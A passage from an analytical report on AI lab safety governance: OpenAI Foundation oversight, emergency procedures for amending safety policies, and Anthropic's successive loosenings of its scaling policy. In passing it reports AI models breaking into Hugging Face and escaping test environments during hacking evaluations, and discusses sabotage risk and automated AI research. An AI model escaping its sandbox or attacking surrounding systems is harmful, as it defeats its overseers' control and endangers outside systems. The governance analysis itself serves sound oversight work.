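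This weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors. If the company's board unanimously loosened the safety policy and Kolter and Christiano objected, the Foundation could in theory replace the directors, but those same directors would cast nine of the Foundation's eleven votes. Anthropic's trust has the opposite weakness, since its trustees are separate from the company's board but can fill fewer board seats than the Foundation can.

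The overlap also affects the committee. If its original members have all stayed, Christiano's arrival gives it five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. Those three would outvote Kolter and Christiano if the two groups disagreed.

The mission-only rule is the best answer to this criticism. On safety matters, a director who sits on both boards has the same duty on each, so helping investors should not conflict with serving the mission. OpenAI must also have its own compliance officer and outside lawyers train these directors every year on their duties to the two boards. But directors bring the same interests and loyalties to both boards.

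Business ties are another concern. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers. A customer might want more capable models sooner but would also suffer if they proved unsafe, so this kind of tie is probably less troubling than a large holding of OpenAI stock. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, and the company's board decides who qualifies.

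Route Fifty's article, by the news organization CalMatters, reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence.

### Part-time members and their sources of information

The committee's members serve part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone whose job was to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for its grants and general operations, and by September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

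Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation had its own safety researchers. It would be wasteful for a committee of five to duplicate a laboratory when it can draw on the company's experts. Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge's trial coverage that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, and Kolter described several of their teams in court.

But these people work for the company and may hesitate to bring bad news to a board that includes their chief executive. A few analysts who worked only for the committee would especially help it judge a long rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, where a small change in a definition could permit much more risk.

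The Foundation appears able to get such help. The memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. However, the board must choose to use this right. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff the committee properly, although the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from late 2026, describes it as doing so.

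The committee may also have lost one of its main sources of information inside the company. In May, Kolter described a preparedness team that dealt with the framework. Later in 2026, OpenAI disbanded that team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, which cited the Financial Times. Senior staff on other teams took over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Specialists may handle each subject better, but the committee might now have to ask several teams for information that one could have provided.

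In November, OpenAI began giving four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, access to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents this as a pilot. If their findings reach the committee unedited by management, the assessors could make up for some of the missing staff.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

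Christiano is the member best placed to question what the company tells the committee. Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later evaluated advanced models for the US government, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The OpenAI Foundation announced the appointment in September 2026, which includes a seat on the committee and a non-voting observer role on the company's board.

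After the appointment, Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, but will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations there. Christiano can still vote on OpenAI's models as a member of the committee. The recusal protects the government from a conflict of interest, but the government loses an expert's help with evaluations.

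Christiano's appointment also fulfilled a commitment to both attorneys general that a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. The *OpenAI Report Card* noted that the appointment came only about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over safety, and suggested it was a public relations move. What Christiano can do with the seat matters more than the motive. Not For Private Gain had asked for a second Foundation-only director with expertise in overseeing the company, and OpenAI chose one of the best-known AI safety researchers. But one expert with other work to do cannot replace a staff and can be outvoted.

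### The annual report on the mission

The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. OpenAI does not appear to have published the first report by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The memorandum sets no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that a report on its first full year should come after that year ends.

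The report might not reveal much when it comes. The memorandum calls for evidence of progress but doesn't list what the company must disclose about safety. OpenAI could fill it with medical research and charitable grants. Not For Private Gain has asked for an account of when the committee used its powers, what OpenAI told it about safety incidents, and what staff and money the committee has. The coalition also wants OpenAI to publish the 2024 written consent and the contract language behind the approval right.

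The contract may need attention soon because OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier. The Foundation's board could give up its Class N stock, but it would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to any material reduction in the stock's rights. The notice rule does not mention the committee's contract. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that both the Foundation's control and the committee's approval right will continue after the listing.

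## Urgent changes made before review

Waiting for a board's approval can be dangerous. If staff discover that a model can break out of its test environment, they should not have to wait ten days for the board to approve a new restriction. An interim change takes effect before review and lapses if the board does not approve it. But a lab could use the same exception to loosen its safety policy a week before a launch, and the model would be in use by the time the board met.

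### When acting first is worth the risk

Suppose a review takes ten days and each day without the change causes 1 unit of harm, so waiting causes 10 units. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the reviewers will reject the change as a mistake, and that a mistaken change does 3 units of harm a day while it is in force. If the lab makes the change before the review, the expected harm from a mistake over the ten days is 0.2 × 3 × 10, or 6 units. This is less than the 10 units of harm from waiting, so the lab should not wait. Even if a mistaken change would prevent none of that harm, acting first prevents an expected 8 units, which is still more than 6.

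The answer is different if a mistaken change would do permanent damage worth 100 units. Acting first then carries an expected loss of 20 units (0.2 × 100) to save the same 10, so the lab should wait unless the chance of a mistake is below 10%. In the reversible case, it could accept a chance of a mistake of up to one in three.

| Situation | Cost of waiting for review | Expected harm from acting first |
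|---|---|---|
| Ten-day review, reversible harm | 10 | 6 |
| Two-day review, reversible harm | 2 | 1.2 |
| Review takes ten days if it comes first, but 30 days once the change is in force | 10 | 18 |
| Ten-day review, irreversible harm of 100 | 10 | 20 |

Acting first is worth 4 units if review takes ten days but less than 1 unit if it takes two, so a reviewing body that can meet quickly removes much of the case for an exception. The third row shows why a deadline matters. Once a change is in force, management has little reason to hurry the reviewers, and in this example acting first has no advantage if they take more than about 17 days.

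The units also don't show who bears the harm. People outside the lab bear most of the danger when it delays a needed safeguard, and much of the damage when a loosening proves mistaken. The lab loses revenue when it delays a loosening, and pays for most of the waste when a safeguard proves unnecessary. Managers who count mainly their own company's losses will therefore overestimate the urgency of loosening and are unlikely to rush into tightening. A mistaken loosening is also more likely to do permanent damage, so loosening may deserve a higher voting threshold too.

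Added caution can still do harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the company's extra safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defense. A filter that blocked defenders for ten days during a wave of attacks could be a serious mistake, but the lab could remove it as soon as it noticed the problem.

A lab rarely needs an exception to add a safeguard, because most requirements in safety policies are minimums. A lab that must test monthly, for instance, can test weekly. It needs an exception only when the policy requires something that has become dangerous. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. If a safety policy had required that evaluation every month, stopping it would have reduced the danger but broken the policy.

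### Emergency exceptions in other fields

Several American regulators have written rules for urgent changes, and these rules differ mainly in what they allow before approval.

| Field | What may happen before approval | Only added caution? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on people | Researchers change an approved study to remove an apparent immediate hazard to subjects | Yes, judged by purpose | Researchers report the change to the ethics board |
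| Nuclear plants | Operators depart from a license condition to protect the public in an emergency | No, though the purpose must be public safety | The plant notifies the regulator within an hour |
| Drug labels | A manufacturer adds or strengthens a warning | Yes | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves or rejects the new label |
| Federal agencies' rules | An agency issues a rule without first asking for public comment | No | The agency publishes its reasons, and a court can strike down the rule |

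Federal regulations on human research require an ethics board to approve changes to a study before researchers make them, "except when necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards" to the subjects. A doctor can therefore immediately lower a dose that is making patients ill, but a researcher who wants to recruit faster because a grant is about to end must wait for approval. In medical device studies, the investigator must report an emergency departure from the plan within five working days.

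The drug label rule is easier to apply because it depends on whether a change strengthens or weakens a warning, so nobody has to decide whether there is an emergency. A manufacturer with new evidence of a side effect can strengthen the warning as soon as the FDA has received its application, but it needs approval before weakening one. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a label did not protect a drug company from a patient's claim that the warning was too weak, partly because the company could have strengthened it on its own. A lab that was similarly free to add safeguards before review could not easily blame its reviewing body for a delay.

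Nuclear operators have a broader exception, because following a safety rule can occasionally make an accident worse. They may depart from the plant's license if the public needs immediate protection and no adequate action within the license is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator, rather than the regulator, must approve the departure beforehand.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats financial emergencies differently from immediate dangers. If a plant would have to shut down or reduce its output while waiting for a license amendment, the commission can skip the usual public notice, but only if the amendment raises no significant new hazard. The plant still cannot act until the commission approves the amendment, and the commission will not skip the notice if the plant created the emergency by applying too late. A lab's policy could make the same distinction by letting management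 act first in immediate danger, but allowing at most a faster review when a launch is approaching.

Federal agencies have the loosest exception. They normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments, but can skip this for "good cause", when the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. In a 2012 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without a proposal. Good cause was the most common reason. Agencies often asked for comments afterwards, but of the 77 major rules in the auditors' sample on which they did, they never responded to the comments on 26. Some of those rules were surely urgent or uncontroversial. Still, an exception used this often is an ordinary way of making rules, and agencies can easily neglect review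 after the fact.

An agency can also use good cause to loosen a rule. In January 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency issued an interim rule that let makers of heavy diesel engines sell engines that exceeded its pollution limits if they paid a penalty. The rule was meant to help one manufacturer, Navistar, which had chosen a technology that did not meet the limits and was running out of the credits that had let it keep selling. Competitors that had met the limits sued, and more than four months after the rule was issued, a federal appeals court found in *Mack Trucks v. EPA* that the agency did not have good cause. A lab that fell behind on its safeguards and declared an emergency because a launch was due would be in much the same position as Navistar, but its competitors would probably have no way to sue.

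### An interim change from start to finish

Suppose a lab's policy requires hacking tests on every model before release and every month afterwards. On a Friday night, an engineer finds that models are escaping from the test environment and reaching the internet. The lab wants to suspend the requirement.

Someone has to declare that the matter is urgent. The engineer should be able to stop the tests immediately, and in the project Hastings-Woodhouse describes, both technical staff and leaders can trigger an emergency pause. Suspending the requirement is a larger step, because it could let the lab release models it has not tested. A senior person who is not responsible for the launch, such as the head of security, could make that decision. Letting the chief executive make it alone would give control of the exception to the person under the most pressure to release the model, but if the lab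 requires five signatures, it may not be able to collect them on a Friday night.

The declaration then needs grounds, and the nuclear rule suggests requiring both an immediate danger and the lack of any adequate way to deal with it under the existing policy. The monthly tests on models already in use meet both conditions, since the lab cannot stop them without breaking the policy. The tests before release do not, because the lab can hold new models back until it has a safe place to test them. The interim change should therefore cover only the monthly tests. This step fails if the grounds are vague enough for the lab to suspend both kinds of test, or if they include harm to the lab's competitive position.

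Next, the lab has to notify the reviewing body. An hour is a reasonable limit for a short message, with the evidence to follow within a day or two. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a system that American intelligence agencies set up for urgent warnings, which in its first year cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any official could write a warning, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. A similar channel at a lab would reach every member of the reviewing body at once, without going through the chief executive's office. The notice should include the old text, the new text and any objections from staff, because even a prompt notice is useless if it describes the change as a technical correction.

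The reviewing body then needs a deadline, say ten days after the change takes effect. If the ten days started only when the reviewers had received all the papers, management could extend the interim change by holding back one document. Reviewers may also cause delay by putting off a difficult meeting once the immediate danger has passed.

If the reviewers have not approved the change by the deadline, it expires and the old rule returns. Management could get around this by issuing the same change again on the eleventh day, so the policy should forbid that unless there is new evidence. More seriously, expiry can be dangerous when the change was protective. In the example, the lab would have to restart tests in an environment that still leaked or withdraw the models from use. A better rule would default to caution when the reviewers don't decide in time. A change that only adds a safeguard would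 stay in force until the reviewers rejected it, while one that permits something new would expire unless they approved it. For a change that does both, like the one in the example, the reviewers could grant a single short extension.

OpenAI has adopted a default of this kind for its own models, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. The safety, security and research teams are called in for the most serious monitoring alerts, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

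Rejecting an interim change is of little use if the lab cannot undo what it has already done under the new text. While the change is in force, the lab should therefore take only steps under it that can be reversed, which rules out publishing a model's weights, for example. Commitments to others can also make reversal difficult, though less obviously. If the lab has promised customers a model that only the interim rule allows, the reviewers will be under pressure to approve the rule, and they may approve a change they would have refused if they had reviewed it before it took effect.

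The last step is to publish a record of each interim change, the reason for it and the reviewers' decision. The lab can withhold details that would help attackers, such as how the models escaped, until it has fixed the problem. The record should include changes the reviewers rejected, as well as how many interim changes the lab made and how many loosened the policy. If half of a lab's amendments in a year were urgent, it is either badly prepared or using the exception for convenience. Outsiders would need a complete list to see this pattern.

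### Anthropic's 2023 emergency clause

A clause in Anthropic's first policy described when Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, but it did not set out a procedure for interim changes. The grounds were very narrow, and a competitor's successful product would not have come close to meeting them. In the example that GovAI quotes, a reckless developer had to be about to cause a catastrophe, and AI had to be useful in defending against it.

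Besides consulting governments, Anthropic promised to present its case publicly as far as possible. Governments might know more than the company about a rogue state's AI program, and they would care less about Anthropic's revenue. But the decision remained with Anthropic, and a government that wanted a more powerful model for its own defense might not advise caution.

Under the clause, Anthropic's board still had to consult the trust and approve the change, as usual. This was sensible, since directors can meet by telephone within hours, and a decision to drop safeguards because the world is in danger deserves at least that much discussion. However, the clause did not provide for the restrictions to return when the emergency ended, so a loosening meant for one crisis could have become permanent because nobody proposed reversing it.

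There is no public sign that Anthropic used the clause before replacing it in October 2024 with a broader one about competitors' safeguards. GovAI thought relying on the broader clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The original clause was less open to this problem because Anthropic could not create an emergency, or plausibly claim one, by choosing a favorable way to measure its own models.

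The July 2026 amendment clause has no separate procedure for emergencies, but the ordinary procedure is fast enough for most of them because it sets no minimum period for notice or consultation. If Anthropic ever gave the trust a veto, it would probably need an emergency procedure, because part-time trustees with outside careers are harder to assemble than a management team.

### OpenAI's fast track

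OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "fast-track" procedure for the rare case that a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. OpenAI gives the example of a change in its understanding of a model's safety that requires an urgent response. In such cases, the internal Safety Advisory Group processes the relevant report urgently, and its chair coordinates with the company's leadership on any immediate reaction.

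This has two of the features a good emergency rule needs. Danger triggers it, so a launch date would not qualify, and it speeds up the group's review without removing it. But the framework applies it to reports about risk, not to amendments. After the group makes its recommendation, amendments go through the standard decision-making process, in which the chief executive or someone they choose has the final say.

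The fast track matters less because a more general provision lets OpenAI's leadership make decisions without the advisory group's participation. OpenAI says the group therefore cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying its advice. This prevents a slow committee from holding up an urgent safeguard. But leadership can use the power without declaring an emergency, and the provision does not limit it to decisions that add caution. Since amendments follow the standard process, leadership could apparently loosen the framework before the group had finished reviewing the change.

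The framework relies on the board to correct such decisions afterwards. The Safety and Security Committee has "visibility" into the process and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This power is valuable, but leadership's decisions have no expiry date and the board has no deadline for reviewing them, so a decision stands unless directors notice it, object and gather a majority. If the change were interim, management would instead need a majority to keep it.

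These provisions date from April 2025. The committee later gained the right to approve safety actions, which may have closed the gap, but the contract that defines that right is still secret.

### OpenAI's changes in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI added safeguards first and left revising its framework for later. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any task where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more secure form, then examined each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume.

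The second emergency came a few weeks later. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and it announced this the next day. It then extended its monitoring requirement from training and evaluations to all internal use of Astra with tools. By August 18 it also required stronger isolation for any model-written code and the strictest security for all work involving Astra.

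All of these changes added caution, and the framework did not forbid any of them, so OpenAI could make them without an amendment. Acting before review was clearly right, because the changes were reversible and waiting for a committee would have left models running in an environment that had already failed once.

It is less clear which event prompted the changes. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent the work was, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's announcement gave the incident, the findings about Astra and rapid progress in its research as reasons. The exact trigger hardly matters here because OpenAI was tightening its rules. If it had been loosening them, a reviewing body would have needed to know which danger justified the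 change, because the justification would end when that danger did.

OpenAI's rewrite of its framework, which it announced on August 18 and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported, went much more slowly. Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It was not clear whether this would be the revised Preparedness Framework or a separate document. If it was separate, a veto that covered only the Preparedness Framework would not apply to it. OpenAI published another account of its safeguards on November 18, but it does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December.

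Meanwhile, OpenAI had made the decisions that the revision was supposed to guide. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On August 28, OpenAI restarted its largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company declared on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later.

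OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule. The framework requires it to specify safeguards but not to include them in the framework, and OpenAI had described its new safeguards publicly before the release. An update to the framework was expected but not required. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards as it needed them, when the framework was meant to set standards in advance. The coalition also noted that OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months, despite promising to review it and consider an update at least once a year.

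Some improvisation was probably unavoidable, because in April 2025 nobody could have known exactly how a model like Astra would behave. The test results suggest that the safeguards were serious. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier model attacked the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed these tests, set the passing standard and judged that Astra had met it, all within a few weeks. If a reviewing body had approved the standard before the results came in, outsiders could be more confident that OpenAI had not set it so that Astra would pass.

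None of the announcements from August 7 to September 3 names a body that approved the new safeguards, the restart of the training run or the judgment that Astra was safe enough to release. In July, OpenAI said it would take its review of the Hugging Face incident to the Safety and Security Committee and the advisory group once it was complete. Such after-the-fact review was appropriate for the emergency restrictions.

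The release is better compared to the irreversible case, because OpenAI could later restrict access to Astra but could not undo an attack that someone had already carried out with the model's help. Four weeks passed between the first warning and the release, which was enough time for a reviewing body that needed ten days to vote on the new standard before OpenAI relied on it. The committee may have voted, since it can halt releases, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

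## How safety policies have been loosened in practice

Labs have usually loosened their safety policies without any emergency. Most of the documented cases are Anthropic's, partly because it publishes old versions and a change log. Critics can find more changes when a lab publishes such records, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to which lab has loosened its policy most.

### The end of Anthropic's implied pause

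Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would have to stop training or deploying a model if its safeguards became inadequate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains this commitment.

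Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic recommends the industry measures but does not promise to take them alone. Some of its earlier promises are now only recommendations, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, which is roughly what the research organization RAND calls Security Level 4.

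In version 3.0, Anthropic also removed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. Under version 2.2, a model would reach that threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Version 3.0 kept the higher threshold, which a model would reach if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

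On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous Opus. The rewrite therefore made little difference to the public at first, but it removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were about to reach.

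Other parts of version 3.0 were stricter. It introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the regular risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. It also added a threshold for models with the opportunity to commit serious sabotage. GovAI pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards.

### The argument over the promise

Anthropic said it had hoped its thresholds would produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous, but that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and Anthropic doubted that one company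 could meet the highest requirements alone. It could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not share them. But he conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that the policy was binding.

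Another argument was that a strict-sounding promise can make a lab less honest in its own reports. If crossing a threshold means an expensive upgrade or a pause, the lab has a reason to conclude that its model falls just short.

The main disagreement is about how other labs and governments would react to a pause. Suppose a careful lab adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its careless rivals add 4. If the careful lab pauses and the rivals gain customers and staff, their share might rise to 6 points, which would increase the total risk from 5 points to 6. If the pause instead alarms governments into regulating everyone, the rivals' share might fall to 2. Karnofsky thought sufficient regulation unlikely. GovAI accepted that the competitive problem was real, but thought a pause would have credibly signaled danger and could have prompted others to act.

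GovAI reacted negatively to the rewrite at first, but became more positive after studying it closely. It compared three options for a lab that could not meet its own requirements. The lab could pause and fall behind, use an exception for competitors' behavior and be tempted to understate its contribution to the risk, or openly drop the promise and offer more information in return. GovAI preferred the last option. It was less troubled than others by the loss of the promise to pause because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But it wanted more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals, and noted that Anthropic would largely be evaluating its own work.

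GovAI also thought that Anthropic's reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed legislation, including limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

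Critics who had believed Anthropic would keep to the old policy were angrier. thezvi thanked Anthropic for admitting that it was not going to keep its promises, but argued that it had still broken them, after people had relied on them in making important decisions. On this view, labs and governments will also find it harder to trust each other's commitments in future.

Both sides are partly right. Anthropic's old policy allowed revision and made an exception for competitors, but that exception appeared in a footnote, while the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models appeared in the opening summary. GovAI agreed that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding and failed to correct them.

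### Would the trust have refused?

Anthropic's board reportedly approved version 3.0 of its safety policy unanimously. If so, the directors whom the trust had elected supported the rewrite, and requiring a supermajority would not have changed the outcome. The policy also required the board to consult the trustees, but Anthropic did not mention their advice in its announcement. They may have agreed, objected or obtained changes to the draft.

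If the trust had held a veto, its three trustees at the time might well have consented to the rewrite. People who own no shares can still find the argument about competitors persuasive, as GovAI's researchers largely did. The rewrite also gave the trustees a new power to approve some risk reports.

A veto could still have affected the terms. The trustees could have accepted the risk reports and the roadmap at once while asking for more time to consider the pause. Anthropic stressed that it was acting before its models reached the higher levels, so waiting a month or two would have done it little harm. The trustees could also have insisted on keeping the lower threshold for automated research until the new risk reports had been shown to work. And if the rules had required the trustees to publish their reasons, people who had relied on the promise would have had an explanation from someone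 other than Anthropic.

The rewrite became more significant in November 2026, when Anthropic determined that it had met the remaining threshold for automated research. Zinner explains that the policy then calls for ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development that other AI systems check for suspicious behavior, and systematic tests of Claude's goals. Protection against theft by states is still only a recommendation. The old policy would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, or to stop. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but it chose both the delay and its length.

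The November determination is also some evidence for the argument about incentives. Anthropic declared, based on forecasts, that it had crossed a line when it could have waited for clearer results. This may have been easier because the declaration no longer implied a pause. But one case can't prove the argument, and a lab hasn't shown much restraint if it admits to crossing a threshold only once the consequences of admitting it are mild.

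### A footnote in May 2025

The clearest example of a lab loosening a rule just before it had to comply is a small change Anthropic made to its ASL-3 security standard. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about the standard, which it first put into effect later that month. The standard already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The amendment extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a capable employee from stealing a model for private reasons.

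Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the biological and chemical danger that the standard addressed came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a trick that defeated the filters was more likely to make this happen than theft. Second, few employees were capable of stealing a model, so they added little to the risk. This is plausible, but a single employee who stole the weights and published them would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

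Anthropic called this a "minor revision", but a veto over every loosening would have covered the footnote. The reviewers could have asked why the problem had come to light so late. The exemption had no end date, but if Anthropic could not build the protection in time, the reviewers might have granted one for three months, with a date for compliance.

About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It argued that capabilities do not arrive in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may be more practical, but a lab that writes a test after seeing a model can adjust the test to fit the result. A board with a veto could have blocked this change too, but it would have had to recognize the danger in what looked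 like an administrative change.

### Four versions in fourteen weeks

Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy between April 2 and July 8, 2026. Its change log lists 14 changes in them, or about one a week, not counting style corrections. The table classifies a change as a loosening if it permits something the old text forbade, and as "mixed" if it also makes the policy stricter in another respect.

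| Version | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | New definition of the threshold for automated research | Mixed |
| | Feedback on risk reports need not come from separate reviewers | Loosening |
| | Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it | Clarifying |
| 3.2, April 29 | Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports | Tightening |
| | Trust must approve the outside reviewers | Tightening |
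| | Trust must receive regular briefings | Tightening |
| 3.3, May 26 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| | Fewer new models need a separate analysis between risk reports | Loosening |
| | Changes of terminology | Clarifying |
| 3.4, July 8 | Narrower threshold for automated research | Loosening |
| | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with ordinary clearance | Loosening |
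| | Risk reports may be up to 30 days behind events | Loosening |
| | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Tightening |
| | Different outside reviewers may take different parts of a report | Clarifying |

Changes to the definitions were the hardest to classify. In February, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) compared progress with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. If extra computing power has sped up research since 2024, this rate is higher than the old baseline and harder to double. But under the new version, models could also cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

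The July version added another condition, that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI. Suppose that this fastest rate was 10 units a year, that research without AI would since have slowed to 6, and that research with AI is running at 13. Progress would meet the April threshold, because 13 is more than twice 6, but not the July one, because 13 is less than twice 10. Anthropic also required that the trend "seems likely" to bring even greater acceleration, whereas in April it had required only that the trend "could".

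Anthropic changed the definition because it wanted the threshold to identify runaway self-improvement. But the company was already close to the threshold of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated that unpublished figures in Anthropic's August risk report implied a factor of 1.97 for the models of July 15, a week after the new definition took effect. It is unclear whether the April wording would have led to a different conclusion. With the company so close to the threshold, a reviewing body would have had good reason to examine the new definition before it took effect.

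The May change made the weapons threshold stricter in one way and looser in another. The old text covered models that could "significantly help" a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new text is stricter in that it covers weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But it applies only to models that could replace a world-leading specialist throughout the weapon's design and use, and a model could significantly help a team without being able to do that.

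Seven of the 14 changes loosened the policy at least in part. If each of those took a trustee a day and a half of reading and discussion, the total would be ten and a half working days in fourteen weeks. This is a lot for part-time trustees with other careers, but not for a body with a few analysts to prepare each decision. The difficulty of the votes is a bigger problem than their number, because judging each of the three threshold changes requires expert knowledge of AI research or biology.

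A veto would probably also have reduced the number of versions, because a lab that needs consent has a reason to save up its changes. Anthropic took just over five weeks to correct ambiguities that readers found in version 3.0, but a board that met twice a year might have left them in place for months. Larger packages would also mix more good changes with bad ones. It would be better to let clarifications and changes that tighten the policy take effect at once, and let the reviewers examine any that they think Anthropic has misclassified.

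### Relaxing a rule without amending it

A lab can sometimes accept more risk without amending its safety policy, so a veto over amendments would not apply. The most open way to do this is through a clause that lets the lab relax its requirements when a competitor has weaker safeguards. From October 2024 until version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar clause since April 2025. Before using it, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

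These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and it may know little about a rival's safeguards. To control this decision, a reviewing body would need the right to approve each use of the clause, or at least to confirm the facts about the rival. Otherwise, it could veto the clause only when the lab first wrote it.

Before version 3.0 of its safety policy, as GovAI describes it, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors did less. It now starts from a lower standard and promises to raise it in certain cases. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model past the threshold for automated research, it must delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it must match them. It must also make a significant effort to match any competitor's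 clearly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, although it need not delay a model to do so.

The first two promises apply only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. Amodei has said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom be able to show that nobody else will soon have a comparable model. The second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. If Anthropic failed to find the required evidence, an independent body would have no change to veto, because the policy text would stay the same.

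Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold leaves even more room for interpretation. In early November, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that the threshold for automated research had already been crossed. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the July models had not crossed it. METR's central estimate was that AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a factor of 2, which falls within that range, so experts can honestly disagree about whether it has been crossed.

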